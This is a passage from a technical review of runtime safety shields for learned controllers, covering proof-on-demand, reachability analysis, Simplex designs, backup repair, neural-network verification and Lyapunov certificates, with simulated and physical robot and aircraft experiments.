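Late proofs would make the backup intervene much more often. With the smallest box, the program attempted 3,068 proofs and the backup intervened 123 times, in about 0.8% of cycles. If every proof had arrived too late, the backup would have intervened at each attempt, or in about 20% of cycles. This estimate is rough, because each intervention would have moved the car to different states. Most of the extra interventions would occur in the early laps. Once the car needs only 40 proofs per lap, late proofs would add interventions in about 2% of cycles.

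Musau and colleagues dealt with the time limit differently: their program first computes a coarse reachable set, then repeatedly halves the time step and recalculates until it has used up its 25 ms. On the model car's onboard computer, this took about 10 ms on average and missed the deadline in at most 0.03% of calculations. On the laptop used for the simulations, it missed the deadline in 2.6 to 2.8% of calculations.

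Musau and colleagues' calculation is also less demanding than a proof on demand. It looks only one second ahead, which they chose because the car can stop within that time at the speeds they tested. A proof on demand has to show that the backup can keep the plant safe for ever. The advantage of this harder proof is that Maderbacher and colleagues' program can store the result, whereas Musau and colleagues' program repeats its calculation in every cycle.

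Jäger and colleagues conclude from their review of existing methods that proof-on-demand gives the main controller the most freedom but risks missing deadlines on small onboard computers. They do the computationally demanding calculations for their own robot before it starts.

### A failed proof does not show that a state is dangerous

In Maderbacher and colleagues' program, a proof fails if the computed reachable set contains an unsafe state, or if the program reaches its limit on how many control cycles it calculates ahead without showing that the backup brings the plant into the known region or another region where it can stay. The program then treats the tested states as unsafe.

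This is the right decision for the shield, but a failed proof does not show that the backup would fail. The unsafe state may be one of the extra states in the over-approximation, or the plant may reach it only from a distant corner of the box. If the program stopped at its limit, a longer calculation might have succeeded.

To prove that the plant is unsafe, the program needs an inner approximation, a set that contains only states the plant can reach. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, compute both this set and an over-approximation for linear systems. Their program makes both sets more precise until either the over-approximation meets the safety requirement, which proves the system safe, or the inner approximation violates it, which proves the system unsafe.

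In the tests, proving a system unsafe took longer than proving it safe. For a model of part of the International Space Station with 273 state variables, the program took 4.3 s to verify a requirement that the system met and 10 s to refute one that it did not. For a version with uncertain inputs, the times were 75 s and 191 s. Other tools were often faster on the unsafe cases, but they only tested whether a proof of safety failed.

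The method does not cover systems that switch between different equations, as the racing car does when it turns. It also cannot prove danger if some state variables have no uncertainty, because the inner approximation is then empty. In such cases, Wetzlinger and colleagues suggest searching for a single simulated run that ends in an unsafe state, which would also prove danger.

After a failed proof, it can be worth trying again with a smaller box or a more precise calculation. Waiting can also help, because the backup has less far to go to reach the known region as that region grows, so a proof that failed in the first lap may succeed in the fifth. If a state is proved dangerous, none of this helps, because the backup controller cannot guarantee safety from there, although a different series of commands might still keep the plant safe.

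### Repairing the backup controller

The procedure that Maderbacher and colleagues added in 2025 searches for such a series of commands. They illustrate it with a plant whose state is a single number that must stay between −3 and 8. In each cycle, the number rises by 2 or falls by 1. The backup controller lowers the number if it is between 0 and 5 and raises it if it is between −5 and 0. Otherwise, the number keeps moving in the same direction.

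If the number is at 6 and rising, the backup lets it rise to 8 and then to 10, which breaks the rule. The existing backup is therefore unsafe from this state, and a better proof can't change that. But two "down" commands would bring the number to 4 and leave it falling, and the program has already proved that the backup is safe from there.

These two commands are a patch, a finite sequence that returns the plant to the known recoverable region. The program finds and installs a patch as follows:

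1. It enlarges the states that the main controller's command would reach into a box, as for an ordinary proof.
2. It generates a candidate sequence of commands. It can go through all sequences up to a certain length, fill in a template for sensible manoeuvres, or simulate what the main controller would do next and copy that.
3. It computes the reachable set after each command. The candidate passes if none of these sets contains an unsafe state and the plant ends up in the known region. It also passes if the plant returns to a set from earlier in the sequence, because the plant can then repeat that part for ever.
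4. If the candidate passes, the program changes the backup controller so that it uses the patch in these states instead of its old rule. All the states along the way join the known region.
5. If the candidate fails, the program tries the next one. If none passes, the backup controller's command goes to the plant.

The guarantee still holds because the program proves the patch safe before using it, and the earlier proof applies from where the patch ends. States that were already in the known region stay there. In the example, the patch raises the upper limit of the region from 4 to 6, and a second patch raises it to 8, the highest value the rule allows.

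Although nobody has proved the main controller safe, the backup can copy its commands because the program checks them like any others. If those commands happen to lead safely back to the known region, the backup can use them.

For the racing car, the team began with a minimal backup controller that covered only states within 1 unit of the centre line with the car facing along the road, and its only command was to stop. Patches had to handle everything else. Each patch turned the car towards one heading for 1, 6, 11 or 16 cycles and then towards another for 5 cycles, holding the heading if there was time left. The program considered every third heading, which gives 12 × 12 × 4 = 576 candidates and covers most U-shaped and S-shaped turns.

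The car needed many repairs in the first few laps and far fewer later. However, repairs declined more slowly than ordinary proofs did with a complete backup controller, and there were more of them overall. Backup interventions decreased only slightly in the later laps. The paper charts successful repairs per lap but does not give an overall success rate.

Simulating ten laps with repair took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone. One likely reason is that the program has to reject all 576 candidates before it gives up when none works. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the backup in a simulator before the machine goes into service. Engineers can then spend less time designing a backup controller. A failed search for a patch again doesn't prove danger, because a manoeuvre outside the template might have worked.

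*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) extends a backup without testing command sequences one by one. The method starts with a set that an existing backup controller can protect. It then computes a larger set around that one, together with a controller that steers the plant from the larger set back to the original within a limited time.

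### What the experiments have not tested

The racing car is a simple system, since only its position changes within a control cycle and its heading and speed stay constant until the next command. The stored region would be harder to manage for more complex machines. The program keeps its proved boxes in a tree that repeatedly divides the state space into smaller cells. Halving a cell along every axis produces 4 cells in two dimensions but 4,096 in 12, the number of state variables in a common model of a drone. Reachability analysis itself can handle many more dimensions, at least for linear systems. Wetzlinger and colleagues verified a heat-flow model with 1,000 state variables in 59 s. But that was a single check over a limited period, whereas proof-on-demand requires many checks over unlimited time and has to store the results.

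Noise is another gap, because Maderbacher and colleagues assume a deterministic plant and describe no sensor errors in the racing experiments. Simulations by Musau and colleagues suggest how much noise could matter. With an exact model and the car's true position, the main controller was in charge 80% of the time. This fell to 52% with a position estimated from sensor data and 25% uncertainty in the model's parameters, and to less than 2% at 45% uncertainty. Noise would probably affect proof-on-demand similarly, because it enlarges the set of states that each proof has to cover, as a larger box does.

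All the racing results come from simulation, so they also leave out the delays of a real machine. Maderbacher and colleagues did not run another shield on the same tracks, and the comparison in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* does not include proof-on-demand. The method in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) is more similar to proof-on-demand, since it also enlarges the permitted set during operation. A fair comparison would give each method the same car, backup controller and cycle time, and would count a proof that arrives too late as an intervention.

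## Can the proofs be prepared before the system runs?

Engineers can make the proofs before operation starts, so the shield only has to look up whether a state belongs to a proved region. This avoids the delays of proof-on-demand. But a proof made in advance must cover every condition the machine might meet, such as every bend in every path, so it tends to be conservative. A calculation made during operation can be limited to the current state and surroundings, but it may not finish before the next command is due.

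Most designs divide the work between the two stages:

| Design | Before operation | In every control cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ellipsoid | Prove one region for all conditions | Test whether the state is inside |
| Separate regions | Prove one region for each range of conditions | Intersect the relevant regions and test the state |
| Real-time reachability | Prove a region around the target | Compute the reachable set |
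| Model predictive shielding | Prove small regions around resting points | Simulate the backup until it reaches one |
| Black-box Simplex | Prove nothing about either controller | Check a complete sequence of commands |

### Fixed ellipsoids

An ellipsoid is the kind of region that takes the least computation to use. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where x lists the deviations from the target state and P is a matrix of constants. If V decreases under the backup everywhere in the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ c, the plant can never leave it. The shield can then test a state with only a few multiplications.

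Standard software can find P by solving linear matrix inequalities, a type of constraint that is easy to optimize over. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that engineers have used this approach for Simplex systems as complicated as one for automated F-16 landing.

### Adding a calculation during operation

A state outside the ellipsoid is still acceptable if a reachability calculation shows that the backup will bring the plant safely back inside. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) combined offline analysis with such a calculation during operation. On an inverted pendulum with a limited actuator, it reports a usable region 227% larger than with the earlier approach. The 2016 journal version, which has the same title, describes the region as "over twice as large". It also reports running the calculation on small embedded processors,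 the first time anyone had done this in real time for systems that mix continuous motion with switching. Musau and colleagues later extended the algorithm for their model racing car.

*WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* describes a version with a guaranteed upper limit on its running time. The program can set its precision according to the time left in the cycle. On one microcontroller, the lowest limit was 32.861 ms, about two thirds of a 50 ms control cycle.

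Model predictive shielding replaces the reachable set with a single simulated run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) argues that proving safety for every state in advance can take time exponential in the number of state variables. New surroundings add to this time because obstacle positions must also become state variables. During operation, the shield only has to check the state the learned controller is about to enter.

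Bastani divides the backup into two parts. A recovery controller steers the robot toward a point where it can rest safely, and a simple controller with a proved invariant region then keeps it there. The recovery controller can be a neural network without a proof, because the shield simulates what it would do from the state in question. If the simulated robot reaches a proved region within a fixed number of steps without a violation, the shield allows the learned controller's command. If the simulation takes too long, the shield can safely treat it as a failure and use the backup.

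Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that has to move right while balancing a pole. The learned controller was safe for the 200 steps it had been trained on. Over 1,000 steps, the cart travelled a good distance, but almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the shield, every visited state was safe in both tests. A version without the recovery controller was equally safe, but the cart barely moved because it could not leave the small regions that had been proved safe.

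The guarantee requires an exact model without disturbances, because a single simulated run does not show how nearby runs would behave. For the cart, the guarantee also relied on a polynomial approximation of the equations. Bastani concedes that the theoretical guarantee does not hold for such approximations, though they are very accurate. Gatekeeper later built on the same kind of simulation.

### Black-box Simplex

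Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for a proof about any part of the backup. They point out that there is no direct recipe for designing a verified backup when the plant is non-linear. Their shield instead always holds one sequence of commands that it has already checked. Each control cycle works as follows:

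1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence that starts with this command and continues with a way to safety.
3. The shield checks that the whole sequence is safe and ends in a state that will stay safe if the last command is repeated for ever.
4. If the check succeeds, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If it fails or takes too long, the shield keeps the old sequence.
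5. The shield sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and removes it from the list.

If the system starts with a safe sequence and the shield's model and check are correct, a wrong proposal or a late calculation cannot endanger the plant, because the remaining commands in the stored sequence are still safe. When both controllers perform poorly, the plant just follows stored sequences more often.

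Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controllers were neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, these networks alone let two come within 175 ft of each other. The black-box shield, with a required separation of 1,500 ft, kept them at least 1,602 ft apart. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 ft apart. The shield let them come within 1,600 ft of each other, so they could stay closer to their direct routes.

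With 15 aircraft, the model had 240 state variables, far too many to divide into cells in advance. The shield kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 ft apart, but these checks were simulations without disturbances. Computing time could also become a problem. On a laptop, the program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions.

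The team also tested checks that account for uncertainty on seven simulated robots, whose motion is linear and much simpler. The reachability calculation took about 1.5 ms with sensor errors and 2 ms with disturbances. Uncertainty about the robots' speed made the set of possible positions grow with every step, because a fixed list of commands does not react to errors, whereas a backup controller that reads the state can correct them.

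The shield also keeps only one plan, which is useful only from the plant's current state, whereas proof-on-demand stores whole regions for later use.

### A core region and the states that lead to it

In their 2026 study, Jäger and colleagues do all the reachability calculations before operation but postpone the choice of which results to use. The state of their path-following robot consists of two numbers: its sideways distance from the path, e, and the angle between its heading and the path, θ. At speed v and turning rate ω they change as

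de/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = ω − vκ cos θ / (1 − κe),

where κ is the curvature of the path. A curvature of 0.5 per metre means a bend with a radius of 2 m, and the sign of κ gives the direction of the bend. The backup steers towards a point further along the path and slows down in bends.

The preparation begins with a small core region that works for every curvature. The team finds it with contraction analysis, which checks whether two runs that start close together move closer. If they do throughout a suitable ellipsoid around the target state, the plant stays inside and converges to the target. The program generates ten candidate shapes by solving a standard equation for the linearized system at different curvatures. For each shape, it searches for the largest size at which it can prove contraction for all curvatures. It uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single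 numbers, and splits a range when the result is too imprecise.

The program then looks for states outside the core from which the backup provably reaches it. El-Guindy, Han and Althoff had already used forward reachable sets in this way to estimate regions of attraction less cautiously than with Lyapunov functions. Jäger and colleagues repeat the calculation for each narrow range of curvatures, for example from 0.85 to 0.95 per metre:

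1. The program starts with one cell that covers all the states under consideration.
2. It uses Taylor models to compute everywhere the robot could go from that cell in the next 3.5 s under the backup.
3. It accepts the cell if the robot never strays more than 1 m from the path and if, at some moment, all its possible states are inside the core.
4. Otherwise it halves the cell and tests each part, up to a fixed number of divisions.

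The longest time any accepted cell needs to reach the core is also stored. Dividing the states and curvatures into small ranges limits the wrapping effect.

An example with one state variable shows how much this can add. In it, a deviation x changes at the rate −x + x²/2 under the backup, and safety requires x to stay between −3 and 3. The backup returns x to 0 from any safe starting value below 2, but above 2 the deviation grows. Contraction requires the derivative of the rate with respect to x, which is −1 + x, to be negative. This holds only below 1, so a core symmetrical about 0 must lie strictly between −1 and 1. The example uses the core from −0.9 to 0.9.

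The program first tests the whole range from −3 to 3, which fails because it contains values above 2. After one division, the program can accept −3 to 0. Further divisions add 0 to 1.5 and then 1.5 to 1.875. From 1.875, x needs about 2.9 s to enter the core. After four rounds of halving, the region is 4.875 wide, compared with 1.8 for the core. It is lopsided, like the true region, which no symmetrical shape could reproduce.

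### Using only the bends that lie ahead

During operation, the robot knows its path, so the region does not have to hold for every possible bend. In each control cycle, the shield estimates which curvatures the robot could meet before the backup has finished recovering. It then intersects only the regions for those ranges:

A_now = the set of states that belong to A_k for every relevant range k.

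Leaving a set out of an intersection can never make the result smaller. Suppose, with invented figures for a robot pointing along its path, that the proofs cover these sideways positions:

| Path | Certified positions |
|---|---|
| Left-hand bend | −0.8 to 0.4 m |
| Straight | −0.6 to 0.6 m |
| Right-hand bend | −0.4 to 0.8 m |

A region that has to work for all paths extends from −0.4 to 0.4 m. If the robot is on a straight that leads into a left-hand bend, the shield can ignore the right-hand bend, and the region becomes −0.6 to 0.4 m. A robot at −0.5 m may then continue under the learned controller, whereas the region for all paths would have required a takeover.

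The safety argument includes an estimate of the coming curvature, which the team makes by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. A fit to many points may underestimate a sudden sharp bend and leave out a region that matters, while sensor noise can cause needless takeovers if the fit uses too few. The team used a narrow window of points in the idealized simulations and a wide one on the physical robot.

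There is also a gap in the argument for paths whose curvature changes during a recovery. Jäger and colleagues state that the intersection guarantees recovery in this case too, but each proof assumes that the curvature stays within one range until the robot reaches the core. A robot that starts recovering on a bend may be in a different state by the time the path straightens, and the proof for straight paths may not cover that state. Switching between two systems can drive a plant away from its target even if each system is stable by itself. A complete proof would have to let the curvature change between ranges during the reachability calculation. No violation occurred in simulations on paths whose curvature changed every 1 to 4 m, which is evidence that the gap is small for this robot, but not a proof.

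### Several backup controllers

A second backup can enlarge the region further, because only one backup has to be able to save the robot. In the example, suppose another backup's proofs for the straight and the left-hand bend both cover −0.3 to 0.5 m. The two backups together then cover −0.6 to 0.5 m. Each backup must cover all the relevant curvatures by itself, so the shield first intersects each backup's regions and then takes the union of the results.

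The shield predicts the state that the learned controller's command would lead to and looks for a backup whose region contains that state, trying the one with the shortest worst-case recovery time first. If it finds one, it allows the command and stores the backup. If it finds none, it hands control to the backup stored in the previous cycle, which can still recover the robot from its current state.

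During a recovery, the shield can switch to a faster backup as soon as the robot is in that backup's region. The path-following robot's shield does this only when the robot is heading back towards the path. The learned controller regains control when the robot enters the core.

The team considered 24 settings of the backup and chose a slower one that aims for 1 m/s and a faster one that aims for 1.5 m/s. Preparing the regions for one setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop, so all 24 would take about 40 hours. Engineers would have to repeat the work if they changed the backup or the robot's model.

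### From equations to a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested the shield in three stages. They began with simulations that used the same equations as the proofs. A copy of the backup stood in for the learned controller, and after two seconds the team reversed its steering for three seconds to create a fault. They ran 1,000 simulations for each arrangement:

| Backup available | Mean distance from path at takeover | Largest distance at takeover | Mean time under backup | Largest distance in any run |
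|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 0.406 m | 0.601 m | 2.819 s | 0.982 m |
| Faster | 0.392 m | 0.656 m | 2.337 s | 0.964 m |
| Both | 0.439 m | 0.706 m | 2.463 s | 0.967 m |

With both backups, the shield could wait until the robot was on average 12% further from the path before intervening than with the faster backup alone, a modest gain, though recovery took slightly longer. The comparison with the slower backup is less clear, because the faulty controller also drove more slowly in those runs. The team did not test the shield with a single region for all curvatures, so the experiments do not show how much the choice of relevant bends contributed.

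The second stage used Gazebo, a physics simulator, with slipping wheels, sensor noise and position updates only once a second. When the shield predicted only one control cycle ahead, the certified regions were no longer reliable, and the robot strayed up to 3.275 m on a gentle circular path. Predicting five cycles ahead still led to violations, but at ten cycles, or half a second, the robot strayed at most 0.812 m. On a winding path with both backups, it stayed within 0.894 m.

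On the physical robot, a prediction of ten cycles was enough to stay within the 1 m limit with either backup alone, but not with both. The team drove the robot in circles of three different curvatures and injected faults at random. The robot never broke the limit in 86 takeovers with a single backup, but did so three times in 43 takeovers with both, straying as far as 1.11 m. Jäger and colleagues attribute these violations to switching directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Adding backups can thus enlarge the region in the model but leave less margin for the model's errors. With a prediction of 15 cycles, the robot stayed within 0.68 m in all arrangements.

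Only the last test used a learned controller. The team trained a neural network to imitate a person driving the robot and let it follow an urban track three times. The shield had both backups and predicted 12 cycles ahead, a setting the team had not tested on the circles. The shield intervened once per run, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.411 m of the path. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track, which the team attributes to breaks in the path.

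Jäger and colleagues conclude that their less conservative region gave the neural network more freedom to act. The shield rarely intervened in their test. But the test included no runs with a smaller region or without a shield, so it cannot show how many interventions the new method avoided or whether the remaining ones were necessary.

The shield's speed is better established. The team measured an average delay of 0.028 ms and a maximum of 4.13 ms over 81,749 decisions on the robot's Intel Core i7 processor. Both leave most of the 50 ms control cycle free, but the team has not proved that the delay can never exceed 4.13 ms. The maximum is almost 150 times the average, and the team has not yet explained the difference.

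### What simulation and ellipsoids offer instead

The same group's earlier delivery robot, a Clearpath Husky, used a simpler preparation but spent longer under backup control. In their 2025 study, Jäger and colleagues estimated the backup's region from simulated runs instead of proving it, and kept the backup in control for at least 12.45 s after every takeover. The 2026 shield returns control as soon as the robot enters the core, which took less than 3 s on average in the simulations with exact equations. The robots, speeds and backups also differ, so the change in switching rule does not explain the whole improvement.

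Simulated runs also missed some difficult cases. On the square track, the shielded robot strayed further than the 0.681 m predicted from the simulations, and as far as 0.936 m with a learned controller whose training the team had stopped early. It stayed within the 1 m limit only because the estimate had left a wide margin. Jäger and colleagues attribute the larger deviations to sharp corners that the random paths in the simulations did not include. A reachability proof would have covered every path within its stated range of curvatures, but it would not have covered sharper corners either.

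Other recent work keeps the ellipsoid and improves the backup that goes with it. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design the backup and its region together. They ask for the largest ellipsoid within the safety limits from which the backup returns the plant to its normal operating range by a deadline. To meet it, V must shrink in each cycle by at least the fraction

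α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/n),

where R is the distance from the target to the furthest safe state, r is the distance to the nearest edge of the normal range, and n is the number of cycles before the deadline. If r is a quarter of R, V must shrink by about 5% per cycle for a deadline of 50 cycles, but by 24% for a deadline of 10.

A tight deadline can make the protected region very small. For an inverted pendulum, a deadline of 1 s produced ellipsoids too small to use, but with 2.5 s Adhikary and Dey obtained eight usable backups, each issuing commands at a different rate. The ellipsoids overlap but cover different states, so together the backups protect more states than any one of them does. In one simulation, the pendulum started outside the region of the backup with an 80 ms cycle, and a backup with a 160 ms cycle brought it back far enough for the faster one to take over. Choosing a slower rate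 when the plant is relatively safe also frees computing time for other programs.

The deadline formula wrongly treats V as a direct measure of distance. In a long, thin ellipsoid, V can shrink by the required amount while the plant is still outside its normal range. However, all the simulated runs that Adhikary and Dey show recovered in time.

Adhikary and Dey's method took about 0.43 s to compute a solution for systems with four state variables, whereas Jäger and colleagues needed 100 minutes for two. Cells also become impractical more quickly as systems grow. But Adhikary and Dey's proofs apply only to linearized models, and they have tested their backups only in simulation.

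## Where can the learned controller itself be proved safe, so that the shield can be switched off?

The proofs so far are about the backup controller, so the shield still has to check each command. Switching the shield off requires a proof that the learned controller's own commands are safe, either in some states or throughout a region that the plant never leaves.

### Searching a network for forbidden commands

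Neural-network verification answers one question: does a given region contain an input for which the network's output breaks a given rule? For a network N, a region X and a set B of forbidden combinations of input and output, the verifier searches for

an x in X such that (x, N(x)) is in B.

A counterexample is an input in X at which the network breaks the rule. If the verifier proves that none exists, the network obeys the rule at every input in X, including untested ones.

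The car approaching a wall can serve as an example again. It travels at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and receives a new command every half-second. Suppose a tiny network with two neurons sets its acceleration a from the distance d to the wall:

a = −5 + max(0, d − 10) − max(0, d − 17).

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. This network brakes fully at 10 m, brakes less as the distance grows, and accelerates at 2 m/s² from 17 m. As under the shield's earlier rule, the car must still have room to stop after carrying out the command. It needs 15 + 1.125a + 0.025a² metres for the half-second and the stop that follows.

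Each neuron is either on or off, and for each combination the network reduces to a linear formula. Between 10 and 17 m only the first neuron is on, so a = d − 15. This obeys the rule up to 15 m. But at 16 m the network accelerates at 1 m/s² and the car needs 16.15 m, so 16 m is a counterexample. Beyond 17 m both neurons are on and the command is always 2 m/s², which is safe from 17.35 m. At this speed, the network needs a shield only between 15 and 17.35 m.

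A network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. The verification problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the size of the network.

Real networks are often easier than this suggests, because most combinations never occur. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that lists only those that do. One test used a five-input network from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the program found only 39,835 regions in the domain it searched, and took 8 s. A network with eight inputs and 512 neurons had 6.4 million regions and took almost 16 minutes.

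Most verifiers calculate bounds on the output instead of listing regions. Between 17.5 and 20 m, the first neuron of the car's network contributes 7.5 to 10 and the second subtracts 0.5 to 3. Combining the extremes gives an acceleration of up to 4.5 m/s², which would break the rule. A better method keeps both terms as formulas in d, which show that they always differ by 7, so the command is exactly 2 m/s². The verifier α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds of this kind through the network. When the bounds are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem into parts and tries again, which is called branch and bound.

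α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of an annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its tasks include 186 checks of ACAS Xu networks. The original verification times for these ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished; the competition now allows 116 s each. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or left out a required counterexample. The number ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an early prototype. If a tool wrongly reports a region as safe, the shield will be off exactly where the plant needs it. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs that other software can check.

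### Running the shield only where the check fails

A network rarely obeys its rule everywhere, but it may do so in most places. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use verification to find those places and run the shield only in the rest. Their method works as follows:

1. A program called ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions and tests random inputs in each. If they all obey the rule, the region is a candidate for operation without the shield. If only some do, the program divides the region further.
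2. Marabou, a verifier that searches exhaustively for a counterexample, checks each candidate. If it proves that there is none, the region is safe.
3. A clustering program merges all the remaining regions into fewer, larger ones, which the software can look up quickly.
4. During operation, the software tests in each step whether the network's current input lies in one of these clusters. If it does, the shield checks the command. Otherwise the command goes straight to the plant.

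Sampling alone cannot replace Marabou. If 919 random inputs from a region all obey the rule, engineers can be 99% confident that at least 99.5% of the region does, but the remaining 0.5% may contain a situation that causes a crash. Sampling is useful because it quickly finds regions with obvious violations, so engineers need not run Marabou on them.

For the car at 10 m/s and distances of 10 to 20 m, halving the range twice divides it well. Marabou could confirm that the controller is safe from 10 to 15 m and from 17.5 to 20 m, which leaves 15 to 17.5 m for the shield. The last 0.15 m of that range is also safe, but separating it would take more divisions and proofs.

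The clusters must contain every region that the verifier has not confirmed, and they may also include some confirmed regions that lie between these. In those confirmed regions, the shield uses computing time to check commands already known to be harmless, and a conservative shield may needlessly override a few of them. An oversized cluster never lets an unsafe command through, because it only makes the shield run more often.

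### How often the shield could stay off

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on two robot-navigation tasks. In the simpler one, Particle World, they selected five policies that had each completed 100 trials without a collision. Verification nevertheless found unsafe inputs in all five.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because 100 trials can easily miss rare failures. A policy that crashes in 0.5% of trials has a 61% chance of completing 100 without a crash. Elsewhere, the paper reports collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62% without the shield. But an unsafe input doesn't prove that the policy will ever crash, because the verifier considers every combination of input values in the region, and the robot may never encounter some of them.

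In Particle World, the shield ran in only 29–45% of steps. This roughly halved the overhead, from 31–40 times with the shield always on to 13–22 times. The reduction is slightly smaller than the share of steps would suggest, presumably because the software also has to look up the clusters. Even so, a policy that takes a small fraction of a control cycle by itself may still need the whole cycle with the shield.

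In the second task, Mapless Navigation, a robot has to find its way without a map, which looks more like a real robot's work than the first task does. The shield ran in 1 to 62% of steps, depending on the policy. Corsi and colleagues skipped the confirmation by Marabou here, so the shield is off in regions that have only passed the sampling test, and the guarantee is probabilistic rather than formally proved.

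### From one decision to a whole trajectory

Even with a formal proof, verification-guided shielding guarantees only that each command obeys the rule. Whether the robot stays safe over a whole journey depends on what the rule requires.

Forbidding a collision during the next half-second is not enough, as the first car example showed. The two-neuron network satisfies such a rule at 16 m, so the shield would be off there. But the network's command takes the car to 10.5 m/s with 10.875 m left, which is less than the 11.025 m it needs to stop.

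The rule must therefore require that every state the plant could be in at the next check after the command, given the worst disturbance in the model, lies in the known recoverable region. The safety argument by induction then still holds, even if the plant leaves the region where the shield is off.

Some rules also depend on the past. The valve of the water tank described earlier had to keep each setting for at least three seconds, so a command can be safe at one moment and forbidden at another, even at the same water level. A verifier can handle this only if the time since the last change is one of the inputs. The shield must also keep tracking this time while it is switched off.

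Sensors raise a similar problem. A network that receives only distances to obstacles gets the same reading whether the robot is moving slowly or fast, although a fast robot needs more room to stop. Either the rule must hold for every state that fits the reading, or the engineers must add speed to the inputs.

One benchmark in the competition, cersyve, is an example of such a complete check. It contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the control policy, the equations of the plant, the safety constraints and a network that marks the safe region into a single large network. The verifier has to prove, for all states within given bounds, that the marked region satisfies the constraints and that the plant never leaves it.

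### Regions that the learned controller never leaves

To do without a shield altogether, engineers need a region that is invariant under the learned controller. One way to find it is the same kind of Lyapunov function that they use for backup controllers. If the plant follows dx/dt = f(x, u) and the network π chooses the command u = π(x), the function V must satisfy

V(x) > 0 everywhere except at the target, where V = 0, and

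dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0.

The second line is the decrease condition. For a plant that the model advances in steps, it becomes V(next state) < V(current state).

A decrease throughout a region does not yet mean that the plant stays there. The single-variable example from the discussion of backups shows why. Suppose that a deviation x changes at the rate −x + x²/2, now under the learned controller, and that it must stay between −3 and 3. With V = x², the decrease condition reads

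−2x² + x³ < 0,

which is true for every x below 2 except 0. The set where V < 4 contains the values from −2 to 2. Since V can only fall, x can never leave this set. A higher limit would not work, because the set would then include values above 2, from which the deviation grows.

The values from −3 to −2 are also safe, but the symmetrical V cannot include them without also including 2 to 3. A lopsided function can include them on their own. For example, if V = x² for positive x and V = 4x²/9 for negative x, V reaches 4 at −3 and at 2, and the certified region covers everything in between. In several dimensions, nobody can draw the right lopsided function by hand, so researchers represent V by a second neural network and train it along with the controller.

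Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give the general argument for discrete-time plants. They prove that the Lyapunov function V decreases at each step from states in a box, then take a larger box containing every state the plant could reach from the first in one step. Let c* be the smallest value of V between the two boxes. If the plant is in the inner box with V < c*, V will be lower after the next step, so the plant cannot land between the boxes. It stays in the inner box, where the same argument applies to the next step. The usable region is therefore the part of the inner box where V < c*.

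As with backup controllers, a region of attraction may contain unsafe states. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train their path-tracking controller on deviations of up to 3 m. If a robot must stay within 1 m of its path, engineers would have to lower the limit on V until the region contained no deviation larger than 1 m.

### Checking the decrease everywhere

Checking the decrease condition is a verification problem like the others, except that the formula now includes the controller, the plant and V. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that this problem is co-NP-complete when V is made of ReLU neurons. A single counterexample easily shows that the condition fails, but proving that it holds can be hard.

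Branch and bound works well in the single-variable example. To check −2x² + x³ < 0 for x between 1 and 1.5, a simple program bounds the terms separately. The first is at most −2 and the second at most 3.375, so the sum is at most 1.375. Because this bound is positive, the program halves the range. From 1 to 1.25, the bound is −0.05, which proves the decrease there. From 1.25 to 1.5, it is 0.25, so the program halves that part again. The bounds for the two resulting pieces are about −0.5 and −0.4, which completes the proof.

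The same program would never finish near the target. On any range that starts at 0, however small, the bound on the first term is 0 and the bound on the second is positive. Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, do this without losing the safety guarantee. They prove the decrease only where V lies between two values, c₁ < c₂, and prove that the plant cannot leave through the sides of the domain. The plant then never leaves the large region where V ≤ c₂, and in finite time it enters the small region where V ≤ c₁ and stays there. It may not settle exactly on the target, but this rarely matters for safety.

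The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and loose bounds make it grow faster. Yarbrough and colleagues simplify the task by dividing the state space along the boundaries where neurons of V switch on or off. V is linear within each piece, so ∇V is constant there and only the motion of the plant and its controller remains non-linear.

### Training controllers that have large certified regions

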